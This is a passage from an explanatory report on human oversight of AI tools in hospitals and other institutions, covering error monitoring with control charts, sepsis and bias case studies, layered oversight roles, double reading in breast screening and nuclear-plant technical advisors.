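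A hospital that discovers a doctor's overrides are doing harm can retrain her or require a second reader. A court administrator can do much less, because judicial independence protects a judge's rulings from such pressure. Virginia's judges seem to have used the risk scores less over time, according to Stevenson and Doleac's earlier discussion paper. An analyst could still privately show each judge how the defendants she released against advice had behaved, without telling her how to decide the next case.

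The catch rates measured in medicine do not transfer to judges and public officials. Researchers know the right diagnosis in a written case, so they can plant a wrong one and count how many doctors accept it. A 30% risk of reoffending isn't wrong merely because the defendant does not reoffend, and giving officials wrong scores about real families or defendants would be unethical. Comparable evidence has to come from cases where officials received wrong scores by accident, which De-Arteaga and colleagues believe are fairly common. They thank Allegheny County for being open about its own accident, because organisations rarely disclose them.

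## What aggregate monitoring finds and what it misses

Aggregate monitoring is mostly keeping records, counting errors and noticing when the count changes. The safety officer in the CT example can do much of this without knowing how to read a scan. But he needs radiologists to tell him which of the tool's outputs were wrong before he can count the errors.

### From logs to action

The officer starts with a log of every case, which should hold the scan, the tool's output, the radiologist's final report and any override. Details such as the scanner, the software version and the patient's age, sex and ethnicity might later help explain a failure. The log must also record what the tool actually received, since a log copied from the finished records would have hidden the fault in Allegheny County's child-welfare tool. EU law requires some of this record-keeping. According to *The AI Act and the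 MDR post-market requirements for semiautonomous AI SaMD*, providers must build automatic event logging into high-risk systems, and hospitals must keep the logs under their control.

He then needs a baseline, the error rate to expect when the tool is working normally. The developer's figure is a poor choice because it comes from other patients and scanners. A few months of local results would be better, but if the tool has been failing since its first day, the baseline will include the failure and later months will look normal.

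To count errors, the monitor needs reference labels. Radiologists could provide these by reading a random sample of scans without seeing the tool's answers. The sample has to include outputs that nobody disputed, because labelling only the overridden ones would miss errors that radiologists accepted. At five minutes a scan, labelling 200 scans takes about 17 hours of a radiologist's time, and labelling 4,000 a month would take 333 hours, or roughly two full-time posts.

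Once he has the labels, he can test whether the error rate differs from the baseline by more than chance would usually explain. If it does, he splits the errors by scanner, software version, site and patient group to look for the cause, which may lie outside the tool. For example, a new radiologist on the labelling team may count faint bleeds that her colleagues ignore.

The hospital must then decide whether to restrict the tool, change its alert threshold, have it retrained or suspend it. Suspending it protects patients from its errors, but patients who are bleeding lose the faster queue. Retraining effectively produces a new tool, so the officer has to establish a new baseline.

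The EU's Medical Device Regulation requires manufacturers to watch for and report statistically significant increases in non-serious incidents, but the AI Act has no such requirement.

### A control chart

A control chart is a simple way to decide whether an error rate has really changed. The officer draws a line at the baseline rate p₀ and two limits at

p₀ ± 3 √[p₀(1 − p₀) / n],

where n is the number of labelled outputs in each period. The square root is the standard deviation of the error rate, so the limits lie three standard deviations from the baseline. Each month he plots the new rate, and he investigates if it falls outside the limits.

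With a baseline of 5% and 1,000 labelled scans a month, the limits are about 2.9% and 7.1%. Sixty errors in a month would be within the limits, but 75 would prompt an investigation. A rate below the lower limit is also worth investigating, because the tool may have improved or the people labelling its outputs may have stopped noticing its errors.

Wide limits keep false alarms rare, but they also delay the detection of real problems. A stable tool would cross them by chance about once in 370 months. In the earlier example, a new scanner pushed the error rate to 7%, just inside the upper limit, so the chance of an alarm in any given month is only about even. Limits at two standard deviations would raise that chance to about 80%, but the officer would also have to investigate a false alarm roughly every two years.

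### How many cases it takes

In a hypothetical example, a tool's error rate rises from 5% to 8%, and three people try to detect the change. One is a doctor who sees 100 of the tool's outputs a month. The other two are monitors at hospitals where the tool produces 4,000 outputs a month. The first monitor has a label for every output, and the second has labels for a random 200.

| | Expected errors at 5% | Expected errors at 8% | Change in standard deviations |
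|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor, 100 outputs | 5 | 8 | 1.4 |
| Monitor, 4,000 labelled outputs | 200 | 320 | 8.7 |
| Monitor, 200 labelled outputs | 10 | 16 | 1.9 |

The last column comes from dividing the change in the error rate by its standard deviation:

(p₁ − p₀) √n / √[p₀(1 − p₀)],

where p₁ is the new rate. The signal grows with the square root of the number of labelled cases, so doubling it takes four times as many labels.

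The doctor is unlikely to recognise the change, because even at the old rate she would encounter eight or more errors about one month in eight. She would also have to spot every error to count them, and the trials of doctors described earlier suggest she would not.

The monitor with 4,000 labels would see the change in the first month, but the one with 200 is barely better off than the doctor. He needs 20 errors in his sample to cross the upper limit, and at the new rate he has less than one chance in five of finding that many in any given month. On average he would wait five or six months, while the tool made about 120 extra errors a month across the hospital. To have a 90% chance of catching the change in the first month, he would need about 1,100 labels, or more than 90 hours of reading at five minutes a scan. Appointing a technical monitor therefore does very little for a hospital that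 gives him no radiologists' time.

Even with a complete set of labels, a monitor who looks only at the total can miss a serious failure. Suppose errors triple in a group that makes up 2% of cases, such as patients who have had brain surgery. The group has 80 of the 4,000 outputs, so its expected errors rise from 4 to 12. The hospital's expected total rises from 200 to 208, only 0.6 standard deviations. On a separate chart for the group, the same eight extra errors are a rise of about 4.1 standard deviations.

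To chart this group separately, the monitor would have to select its cases for labeling, because a random sample of 200 outputs would contain only about four of them. He would also have to think of charting the group, and a radiologist is more likely than he is to know that earlier surgery causes the tool to make errors. If he kept charts for 50 groups of this size, he should expect a false alarm about every three months, because counts in small groups vary widely by chance.

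### Faults present from the start

Control charts show changes, so they are little help with a tool that has worked badly since its launch. To find such a fault, someone has to measure the tool against an outside standard. The best-known examples from medicine are several years old and involve much simpler systems than today's language models.

In 2018 Epic Systems, a US company that sells electronic health records, released a model that warns staff when a patient may be developing sepsis. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested it on 38,455 hospitalisations at Michigan Medicine, about 7% of which involved sepsis. Its AUC was 0.63, compared with 0.76 to 0.83 in Epic's own documentation, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short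 among Michigan Medicine patients*. NHLBI, the US heart, lung and blood institute, reports that the model missed 1,709 of the 2,552 sepsis cases, or 67%, although it sent alerts in 18% of all hospitalisations. Only 12% of the alerts were for patients with sepsis.

Doctors and nurses would almost certainly have noticed the false alarms, since seven out of eight alerts were wrong. The missed cases were harder to notice, because a doctor who treats a few septic patients a month can't tell whether the model normally misses a third of them or two thirds. The Michigan researchers could tell because they had data on thousands of patients and applied one definition of sepsis to all of them.

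Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital encounters at four US health systems, each of which had first tuned the model on its own past patients. The AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92. The old version kept running silently on the same patients, and the new one did better at every site. A hospital could use the same method to test any software update before staff see its output.

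Hospitals still needed local checks after the improvement. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, the University of Michigan had to set its alert threshold at a score of 14, while Emory Healthcare in Georgia could set it at 37. With Emory's threshold, Michigan would have caught far fewer cases. At the thresholds that caught 60% of cases, between 13% and 26% of flagged patients developed sepsis, so most alerts were still false.

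The 2021 findings also did not end use of the first version. According to Epic, more than 100 healthcare organisations still used it in August 2025. Some may have found that it worked acceptably for their own patients, since its results varied widely. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) cites outside tests of the first version with AUCs from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83. A hospital would need its own figures to know how well the model works for its patients.

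### Unfairness across a group

US health systems also use algorithms to choose patients for programmes that give people with complex illnesses extra attention from nurses and more appointments. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) studied one such algorithm at a large academic hospital, using data from 2013 to 2015 on 6,079 Black patients and 43,539 white patients. The hospital automatically identified patients for the programme if they scored above the 97th percentile. Doctors considered whether their own patients who scored above the 55th would benefit.

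The researchers asked whether Black and white patients with the same score were equally ill. In symbols, a fair score by this standard satisfies

E[Y | R, W] = E[Y | R, B],

where R is the risk score, Y is a measure of health, W and B stand for white and Black patients, and E means the average. The algorithm failed this test. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients had 3.8. Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that correcting the disparity would raise Black patients' share of those receiving extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

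The algorithm predicted how much a patient's care would cost, on the assumption that sicker patients cost more. But Black patients had less access to care, so the health system spent less on them than on equally ill white patients. A doctor reviewing one patient's score might have thought it a little low for someone so sick, but she could not have known that scores were too low for Black patients throughout the system.

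A technical monitor could easily have missed the bias too. A monitor who used cost as the reference label, as the developer did, would have repeated the mistake of assuming that cost reflects health. By some measures of accuracy, cost looked like a good stand-in. The researchers found the bias by comparing the scores with diagnoses, blood tests and blood pressure readings. Someone has to know medicine to choose such measures, even if averaging them takes only statistics.

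Some forms of unfairness may be detectable in a single output. Biewer, Baum and colleagues (2023) designed a monitor that runs alongside a system and alerts the human overseer when a person's score looks unfair. They illustrate it with a hypothetical university that scores applicants for a PhD programme by their grades, a test result and the ranking of their last university. The monitor's rule is that similar applicants should receive similar scores:

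d_out(P(i), P(i′)) ≤ f(d_in(i, i′)).

Here i and i′ are two applicants, P gives their scores, d_in measures how different the applicants are, d_out measures how different their scores are, and f sets how large a difference in scores is acceptable. The software searches for applicants whose scores would break the rule. If it finds that raising an applicant's grade average from 3.7 to 3.8 would change their score by 40 points, the overseer can review the case before rejecting them.

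This gives a case reviewer something that previously required data on many people. But the university still has to decide how to measure similarity, for example whether ten places in the ranking count for as much as a tenth of a grade point. The rule might also have missed the bias in the healthcare algorithm. Two patients with similar past spending could receive similar scores, as the rule requires, even if one was much sicker. Finding that kind of unfairness requires comparing groups over many cases, which Gaube and colleagues treat as a task for longer-term oversight.

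### Who decides what counts as an error

The dispute over Epic's first sepsis model was partly about how to define sepsis. NHLBI explains that the Michigan researchers used criteria from US public health and insurance agencies, while the developer's definition relied on the treatment and care patients received. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers said Epic's analysis was not wrong, but that a definition based on billing codes alone was imprecise and not the one that matters to patients. Both sides could calculate correctly and still reach different error rates, and a monitor without clinical knowledge would have no good way to choose between the definitions.

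A model's measured accuracy also depends on whether the hospital counts by patient or by score. The second version of Epic's model recalculates each patient's risk every 15 minutes. At Michigan, 13% of the patients who crossed the threshold developed sepsis at some point during their stay. If the hospital instead counts each score as a separate prediction of sepsis within four hours, staff would have to evaluate 69 alerts to find one case. The per-patient figure is more useful for judging whether the model picks out the right patients, and the per-score figure for judging how much work it could create for nurses if they received every alert.

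Excluding some patients can also make a tool look better than it is. Following the developer's advice, Wong, Currey and colleagues left out patients who met the criteria for sepsis in their first hour without a blood count. At Michigan these were 30% of all sepsis cases. If they count as misses, the share of cases caught falls from 60% to about 42%. Leaving them out may be reasonable, since a patient who arrives with obvious sepsis does not need a prediction. A monitor who reports the 60% should state which patients it covers.

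Expert labels also arrive too late for many purposes, and some cases never get one. In the partly autonomous prostate MRI workflow described earlier, the tool's output becomes the final diagnosis for scans it confidently clears. The hospital gets expert labels for those scans only if it has radiologists read a sample of them. Otherwise, it might learn of a missed tumour only years later, when the patient develops symptoms.

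Given these difficulties, a hospital may want to count overrides instead, since its software already records them, but overrides can fall even as errors rise. In an invented example, 5% of a tool's 4,000 outputs are wrong, and doctors override 60% of the wrong ones and 5% of the right ones, which makes 310 overrides. If the error rate rises to 8% and the doctors behave as before, overrides rise to 376, which gives the monitor a useful warning. But if the doctors have meanwhile come to trust the tool more, they might override only 45% of wrong outputs and 3.5% of right ones. Overrides would then fall to about 273 even though the tool makes 120 more errors, and the monitor might conclude that the tool has improved.

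### When treatment changes the outcome

A prediction can change the outcome that the monitor later uses to judge it. Suppose a tool flags 100 patients who would all develop sepsis without early treatment. Doctors give them antibiotics, and 30 never develop sepsis. The record will show 70 correct alerts and 30 false ones, although all 100 were correct. The tool therefore looks less accurate when doctors prevent more cases. If the developer then retrains the tool on these records, it may rate such patients as low risk and stop flagging them.

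The distortion can also go in the opposite direction. Wong, Currey and colleagues counted a patient as septic if organ function had worsened around the time of a suspected infection. They treated an infection as suspected if a doctor had ordered a culture of blood or another body fluid and the patient had received at least two doses of antibiotics. An alert could therefore help a patient meet the definition by prompting a worried doctor to order both the culture and the antibiotics. This would make the new version look more accurate than the old one, whose scores the doctors never saw.

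The study gives some evidence that this effect was small. If alerts had been producing many extra labels, sepsis rates would probably have risen after the new version went live, but they stayed in line with earlier years at all four sites. The researchers also repeated the analysis using only scores from before the first sign that a doctor suspected sepsis, such as an order for antibiotics. The AUC fell only slightly, to between 0.80 and 0.90. The restriction also matters because a warning that comes after the doctor has started treatment is of little use, even if it is correct.

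A hospital can avoid both distortions by running a tool silently before launch, so that its predictions can't influence anyone. Once the tool is in use, the cleanest method is to withhold some alerts at random, much as the Dane County trial withheld risk scores from judges in about half the hearings. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (2026) cites research that links each hour's delay in treating sepsis to a 4% increase in mortality. Withholding alerts would therefore be hard to justify if the hospital already believes they save lives, which makes it harder to measure how well a successful tool predicts the longer it has been in use.

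### False alarms and hidden harm

Labels are slow and expensive to obtain, so monitors often have reason to watch the tool's inputs instead, which they can do the same day and without a doctor. A sudden rise in blank fields or unusually dark images may reveal a broken database query or a badly adjusted scanner before anyone has confirmed an error.

But a change in the inputs may not harm anyone. With 4,000 patients a month whose ages have a standard deviation of 20 years, a rise of a year and a half in the average age would be more than three standard errors. A chart of patients' ages would trigger an alarm, but the tool may read the scans of slightly older patients just as well. As a hospital collects more data, smaller differences will look significant. If the officer asks radiologists to investigate every alarm, they will soon stop taking him seriously.

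Harm can also increase while the inputs and the tool stay the same. Suppose surgeons develop a safe operation for small bleeds that they previously left alone. The tool misses as many small bleeds as before, but each miss now deprives a patient of a useful treatment. The officer would see nothing unusual in his data, but a radiologist or surgeon would understand that the old threshold was no longer good enough.

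Averages can hide changes in how serious the errors are. Suppose the tool makes 200 errors in 4,000 scans, of which 190 are false alarms about harmless calcifications and 10 are missed large bleeds. After a software update, it makes 150 errors in the next 4,000 scans, of which 120 are false alarms and 30 are missed large bleeds. The most dangerous errors have tripled, but the officer's dashboard would show a clear improvement because the overall error rate has fallen from 5% to 3.75%, below the control chart's lower limit.

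The technical monitor could chart large bleeds separately if doctors told him to, and he would easily see the change if every scan were labelled. But with only 200 labels, he should expect to find one or two missed large bleeds per month after the update, up from one every two months. For rare and severe errors, a report from the radiologist who finds one will usually be quicker than any chart.

### How many hospitals check their tools

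Most US hospitals that use predictive AI say they check at least some of it on their own patients. *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) analyses a national survey by the American Hospital Association. In 2024, 71% of hospitals used predictive AI connected to their electronic health records. The table shows the share of these hospitals that carried out each kind of check.

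| Kind of check | At least a few models | All or most models | All or most models, independent hospitals | All or most models, hospitals in a larger system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 82% | 71% | 41% | 76% |
| Bias | 74% | 57% | 31% | 62% |
| Evaluation or monitoring after launch | 79% | 58% | 38% | 62% |

These are the latest national figures on local checking, and they probably overstate how much hospitals monitor. The person who knows most about a hospital's IT, typically the chief information officer, answered for the hospital. The question about post-launch evaluation covers both a single evaluation and continuous monitoring, so a hospital that tested each tool once could answer yes. The survey also did not ask how many outputs a hospital labelled, and a check based on 50 cases could easily miss a rise in errors from 5% to 8%. About 15% of respondents did not know whether their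 hospital had evaluated its models for accuracy, and 21% did not know whether it had evaluated them for bias.

Checks became more common overall between 2023 and 2024, but not at independent hospitals. Among hospitals in larger systems, the share that checked all or most of their models for accuracy rose from 66% to 76%, while among independent hospitals it went from 44% to 41%. Critical access hospitals, which are small and mostly remote, also lagged, with 47% checking all or most models for bias and 47% evaluating them after launch.

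The survey can't show that these hospitals lack the money, because Chang and colleagues did not report on costs and hospitals may also lack staff, data or interest. The software a hospital already has may matter too, since 80% of the leading electronic records supplier's customers checked for accuracy, against 52% of other suppliers' customers. But money seems likely to be part of the explanation. Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026) found in *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* that hospitals with high operating margins were more likely to have adopted AI, and a hospital that struggles to pay for a tool will probably also struggle to pay radiologists to label its outputs.

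A small hospital may have too few outputs to detect a rise in errors quickly, even if it can afford to label them all. If its tool produces 300 outputs a month and the error rate rises from 5% to 8%, expected errors rise from 15 to 24, or about 2.4 standard deviations. That change will probably not cross the limits in the first month. Several small hospitals that use the same tool could pool their results, as those in a larger system can already do. They would still need to look at each site separately, because the pooled total could hide a fault in one hospital's scanner, just as a hospital's total can hide errors in a small patient group.

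The 2024 survey also gives some idea of who evaluates the AI. Two thirds of the hospitals named a committee or task force for predictive AI, and 60% named department heads. Only 41% named IT staff, the least common answer apart from "none of the above". Three quarters named more than one of these. The survey doesn't show who sits on the committees or how much time they have, so it's unclear how many hospitals employ anyone like the safety officer.

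These figures leave out generative AI, whose use is growing fast. Richwine and colleagues report that 77% of US hospitals used it in 2025, more than double the share a year earlier, and that 73% used AI to draft notes from recordings of visits. These notes are harder to check than a sepsis prediction, which eventually turns out right or wrong, because every sentence in a note can be accurate while an important symptom is missing. To label the note, a clinician has to compare all of it with what the patient said, which may take longer than reading a scan.

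## How oversight teams divide the work and whether teams do better

The person who spots a pattern in a tool's errors often can't switch the tool off. Gaube and colleagues therefore divide oversight into at least three layers. Real-time oversight deals with single outputs before they cause harm. Systemic oversight follows the tool's behaviour over many cases, and can change the tool or how people work with it. Compliance oversight enforces regulations and contracts. In the CT example, the radiologist works in the real-time layer and the safety officer in the systemic layer. Regulators, accreditation bodies and the hospital's own compliance officers work in the compliance layer, and learn about problems from audits, adverse event reports and negligence claims.

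The layers are sets of duties, so one person can work in more than one. A senior radiologist might read scans in the morning and audit her colleagues' reports in the afternoon. The layers form a team because people working in one can escalate issues to another.

### From an override to a suspension

Suppose again that the hospital installs a new scanner and the tool starts to miss small bleeds. The table shows how the problem passes up from one role to the next. The roles and powers come from Gaube and colleagues' CT example, but the details of the failure are invented.

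| Event | Who acts | What they know | What they can decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tool misses a bleed | Radiologist | This patient's scan and history | What this patient's report says |
| Six similar reports arrive in two weeks | Safety officer | All six scans came from the new scanner | Whether to take the pattern to the committee |
| The committee assesses the risk | Radiology governance committee | The officer's findings and the radiologists' opinion of the harm | Which patients the tool may serve |
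| The hospital suspends the tool | Clinical lead | The committee's assessment | Whether staff may use the tool at all |
| The hospital reports the fault | Regulator | What this hospital and others have reported | Whether the developer must retrain or withdraw the tool |

At each step, people have more power over the tool but less first-hand knowledge of the patients. The clinical lead may never see any of the six scans, so her decision can only be as good as the reports she receives.

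The weakest step is the first, when the radiologist has to report the tool's error. Once she has added the missed bleed to her own report, her patient is safe and she has 30 more scans to read. Gaube and colleagues expect her to document clinically significant discrepancies where the rules require it, so she can correct a small error without documenting it. If radiologists correct 20 misses in a month and report one in five, the officer receives four reports, perhaps from four people on different shifts. Software that compares the tool's output with the signed report could send him all 20 without any extra work for the radiologists, although it would not find bleeds that the radiologists also missed.

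Scheduled meetings add delay. If the officer reviews reports weekly and the committee meets monthly, a new problem waits about 18 days on average before anyone with power over the tool discusses it. If the tool misses two extra bleeds a day, radiologists would have to catch about 37 without its help by then. Gaube and colleagues therefore want reviews after incidents, sudden changes in performance and software updates, as well as at fixed intervals.

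Their air traffic control example gives frontline staff more power. Controllers and their supervisors can disable a malfunctioning system themselves, because a committee would be too slow. A hospital could similarly let the senior radiologist on duty pause the tool until the next working day. If the pause was a mistake, some patients would lose their faster place in the queue, but the hospital could reverse the pause within hours.

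The same example includes safety engineers who find the causes of problems that controllers report and translate those problems into technical specifications for developers. A hospital also needs someone to do this. A radiologist may give a useful warning, such as "It keeps missing thin bleeds near the skull", but a developer needs to know which scanner, image settings and software version produced the misses.

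### The sepsis alert that Michigan switched off

The University of Michigan's hospital had to use such a chain in spring 2020, while running the first version of Epic's sepsis model. Nurses reported that alerts from the model had risen to a level that felt untenable, according to Michigan Medicine's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike*. The hospital's governing committee for clinical AI then deactivated the model, according to DHInsights' *Predictive models need monitoring to avoid dataset shifts*. It did so in April, three to four weeks after the hospital admitted its first COVID-19 patient.

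In *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) later checked the nurses' impression against the records of four health systems, including Michigan's. The model flagged 953 of 10,159 patients a day (9%) three weeks before each system's first COVID-19 case, and 1,363 of 6,634 (21%) three weeks after it. Staff had 43% more alerts to deal with, although the hospitals held 35% fewer patients.

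The nurses were right about the number of alerts, but that does not prove the alerts were wrong. One explanation is dataset shift, a mismatch between the data used to build a system and the data it processes in use. Fever became a weaker sign of bacterial sepsis in hospital once many patients had COVID-19. But hospitals had also cancelled planned operations, so the remaining patients were sicker on average and more of them may have warranted an alert. Wong and colleagues did not measure the model's accuracy, and they point out that even accurate alerts can disrupt care when staff are short of time.

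Across the 24 hospitals, the share of patients with alerts rose from 9% in the week of the first case to 11% a week later and 15% the week after that. A technical monitor could have seen this rise without asking anyone for reference labels, but could not have told from the figures whether nurses were still able to respond to each alert. The nurses knew that but had no authority to switch the model off. The committee had that authority, and it had a channel for complaints from the wards. Without that channel, the nurses would most likely have ignored the alerts while the model kept running.

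In *Supplement to "The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence"*, Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues advise hospitals to set up such a committee, with expertise in both the AI system and its clinical use, and to work with developers on continuous monitoring. Complaints from the wards can't replace that monitoring, because they were about too many alerts and would not have revealed the sepsis cases the model missed.

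### When a colleague is also checking

At Michigan, the nurses and the committee did different jobs. Hospitals also put two people on the same job, hoping that the second will catch what the first misses. If one reviewer corrects 60% of wrong outputs and an equally good colleague corrects 60% of the rest, together they correct 84%. This assumes that the second reviewer works as hard as he would alone, and that the errors his colleague missed are no harder to spot than the others.

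People often put less effort into a task when they share it, which psychologists call social loafing. *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* describes two laboratory experiments on double checks, set in chemical production. Participants did three tasks at once, including quality control, which they did either alone or before or after a partner. In one experiment, the second person did not see the first person's ratings, and neither of them loafed. In the other, the second person saw the ratings of a highly reliable partner and checked substantially less. They did not spend the saved effort on the task that was theirs alone, so they weren't simply using their time better. The first person, who knew that a partner would see their ratings, worked as hard as someone working alone.

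In these experiments, people put in less effort when they could see a partner's answer, but not simply because they had a partner. A radiologist who reads a scan after the AI tool has marked it also sees an earlier answer. If a senior colleague then reviews her report with the tool's output attached, he has two earlier answers to rely on.

People can also search less attentively without appearing to work less. In *Lean back or lean in?*, Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023) asked people to look for defects on circuit boards, either alone or after a robot had inspected the boards and marked the defects it found. The robot was reliable but missed five defects. People working alone found an average of 4.2 of these five, compared with 3.3 for people working with the robot. Both groups examined almost all of each board and did not rush. A hospital that monitored reviewers by how long they spent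 on each scan would not detect this kind of inattention.

These were short experiments in simulated factories, and participants knew nobody would be hurt. Doctors have stronger reasons to stay alert, but they also have months or years to learn that the colleague who checks before them is nearly always right.

A supervisor who sees only summaries may also be unable to tell whether her team's judgments are independent of the AI. *Designing for Oversight* (Narayanan and Feigh, 2026), an empirical study of supervision in decision-making teams, examines the combined impact of dependence on AI and the abstraction of information. Both could easily arise in a hospital. Suppose a senior radiologist receives a daily list in which two colleagues and the tool agree that 40 patients have no bleed. If both colleagues followed the tool, their agreement adds no independent opinion. She can't tell from the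 list whether that happened, so she would have to open some of the scans herself or ask for the readings her colleagues made before they saw the tool's answer.

### Who was supposed to act

A team can also fail when every member does their own job carefully. Gaube and colleagues describe hiring software that transcribes recorded job interviews and scores each applicant's fit from 0% to 100%. Poor audio causes transcription errors, particularly for applicants whose first language is not English, and these errors can lower an applicant's score. A hiring manager checks whether the software is adequate for each applicant, a technician watches for shifts in different groups' scores, and a compliance officer judges whether reported problems amount to unfairness.

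When Gaube and colleagues wrote down the roles and decision thresholds for this example, they found a risk that responsibility would be diffused across two formally designated overseers. The technician and the compliance officer can each stop the software, and both are instructed to use their own discretion. Suppose the scores of non-native speakers fall by five points. The technician might report the drop and wait, because fairness is the compliance officer's field, while the compliance officer waits for the technician to confirm a technical fault. The software would then keep scoring applicants, although both overseers would have a record of acting properly.

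More training would not help either of them. The company has to say who must decide, by when, and what happens if nobody does. It could, for example, require the technician to stop the software whenever the gap passes five points, and let only the compliance officer restart it. Gaube and colleagues also suggest that compliance officers monitor communication between front-line operators and developers. An officer who did this would see this kind of delay and could ask why a report from three weeks ago has no reply.

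### What a second reader adds

Breast screening provides evidence on double checks at a much larger scale than laboratory studies do. According to *Service and clinical impacts of reader bias in breast cancer screening*, the European standard is for two readers to examine each mammogram and a third to settle disagreements, whereas one reader is the norm in the United States.

*Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading* covers 99,013 mammograms. Two radiologists read each one without seeing the other's decision, and the programme recalled the woman for more tests if either radiologist wanted to.

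| | First reader alone | Both readers | Added by the second reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women recalled | 2,928 | 3,540 | 612 |
| Cancers found | 616 | 698 | 82 |
| False alarms | 2,312 | 2,842 | 530 |

The second reader raised the number of cancers found by 13%. Each extra cancer required about 1,200 extra readings and came with six or seven false alarms. Of the women whom only the second reader recalled, 13% had cancer, compared with 21% of those whom the first reader recalled. The first readers had already recalled most of the women with obvious cancers, so the lower rate doesn't mean the second readers were less skilled.

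Finding more cancers may not bring an equal gain in health. *Optimising breast cancer screening reading* cites an analysis of the English screening programme in which the cancers that only the second reader found were smaller and less aggressive, and had spread to fewer lymph nodes. Some women with these cancers will have benefited from early treatment, but others may have been treated for a cancer that would never have harmed them.

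Blinding seems to matter here, as it did in the laboratory. Readers who can't see their colleague's decision recall more women and find more cancers than readers who can. Even so, European guidance, which used to recommend blinding, now recommends it only for research studies, and UK reporting systems let second readers look up the first reader's decision. A second reader with a long queue may rely on that decision, since agreeing with it is quicker than searching the image again.

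The main drawback of double reading is extra recalls. Arbitration by a third reader reduces them and causes very few cancers to be missed. In the English analysis, double reading with arbitration led to fewer recalls and found more cancers than single reading would have.

The earlier example of a reviewer who made a good tool worse shows why the rule for combining opinions matters. She corrected 60% of the tool's 50 wrong outputs but overrode 5% of the 950 right ones. The next table adds a second, independent reviewer with the same rates. In the last row, a third person considers every objection and decides correctly 80% of the time.

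| Who decides | Wrong outputs corrected | Right outputs spoiled | Errors remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tool alone | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| One reviewer | 30 | 47.5 | 67.5 |
| Two reviewers, either can override | 42 | 92.6 | 100.6 |
| Two reviewers, both must object | 18 | 2.4 | 34.4 |
| Two reviewers and an arbiter | 33.6 | 18.5 | 34.9 |

If either reviewer can override the tool, the second one catches 12 more errors and adds 45 new ones. Requiring both to object avoids nearly all the new errors but leaves 32 of the tool's own. The arbiter leaves about the same total number of errors but corrects almost twice as many of the tool's, so she is the better choice where a missed bleed is worse than a needless change. However, she would have to examine about 135 of every 1,000 cases, on top of the 2,000 readings by the other two, and few hospitals could afford that for every tool.

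A machine can provide the second check, as long as it isn't the machine that the team is supposed to be checking. *Is single reading with computer-aided detection (CAD) as good as double reading*, a systematic review, describes a 2008 trial that compared two human readers with one reader who used detection software. Among the 28,204 women screened, both methods found about seven cancers per 1,000, but the reader with software recalled 3.9% of women, compared with 3.4% for the pair. The software is long out of date, but the trial is still a useful example.

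Even with perfect blinding, two radiologists can miss the same errors. Suppose that 30 of the tool's 50 errors are easy to see and 20 are invisible on a single scan. Each radiologist corrects all 30 easy ones, or 60% of the total, so the second adds no corrections, however diligent. To find the other 20, the hospital needs someone who looks at different evidence, such as the patients' later scans or each scanner's error rate.

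### The engineer in the control room

Nuclear power plants in the United States have tried pairing licensed operators with a technical expert. A reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania had a serious accident in March 1979, and human error was a major contributor, according to *Issue 134* from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). The NRC responded by creating the post of shift technical advisor. The operators already knew how to run the plant, and the advisor was meant to add engineering knowledge. The advisor's two functions were to assess accidents as they happened and to learn from operating experience, which correspond roughly to the real-time and systemic layers.

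Doane explains in *Elimination of the Shift Technical Advisor for the NuScale Design*, a paper for the NRC's commissioners, that the separate advisor was meant as a short-term measure. In October 1985 the NRC issued a policy that allowed one person to be both senior operator and technical advisor if they had a suitable degree or professional licence. The next year it encouraged plants to combine the two posts, according to the NRC's *Issue 175*.

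The 1985 policy presented the combined post as one of two ways to give a shift the technical and academic knowledge it needed. This makes sense if the crew lacks knowledge, and a hybrid role also spares the operators from having to explain the plant to an outsider during an emergency. But a crew can also fail because everyone has settled on the same wrong explanation. A senior operator who doubles as advisor then has to question his own explanation, without the distance of an advisor who isn't operating the plant.

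Combining posts also leaves fewer people on shift. Events at several plants later led the NRC to ask whether evening and night shifts had enough staff to do everything an emergency required. Some plants had given shift staff extra duties in the fire brigade or security response. Every role was filled on paper, but during a fire one person could be needed in two roles at once. A hospital that names its night radiologist as AI safety lead could have the same problem, because the tool is most likely to need attention when she is busiest.

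NuScale, a company that designs small reactors, has since proposed to remove the advisor from its control rooms. Doane describes the NRC staff's approach to approving this as performance-based and a departure from existing practice in both the agency and the industry. We can't tell from these decisions how many accidents the advisors prevented. But the approach to NuScale suggests that hospitals would be sensible to measure how a team performs without its technical specialist before removing the post.

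### Designing for overseers who fail

The NRC added an expert because it no longer thought the crew knew enough. Laux (2024), in *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence*, argues that institutions should design the role of AI overseer with distrust from the start. He argues that research has found overseers unreliable, since they may lack competence or have harmful incentives.

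The idea comes from democratic theory. Citizens can trust a government partly because elections, courts and public records guard against officials who fail or cheat. Laux derives six principles for AI oversight from this idea: justification, periodic mandates, collective decisions, limits on what any one institution may do, accountability that courts can enforce, and transparency. In the CT example, the hospital might appoint the safety officer for two years at a time, publish how often the tool fails, and bar the department that bought the tool from deciding alone whether to keep it.

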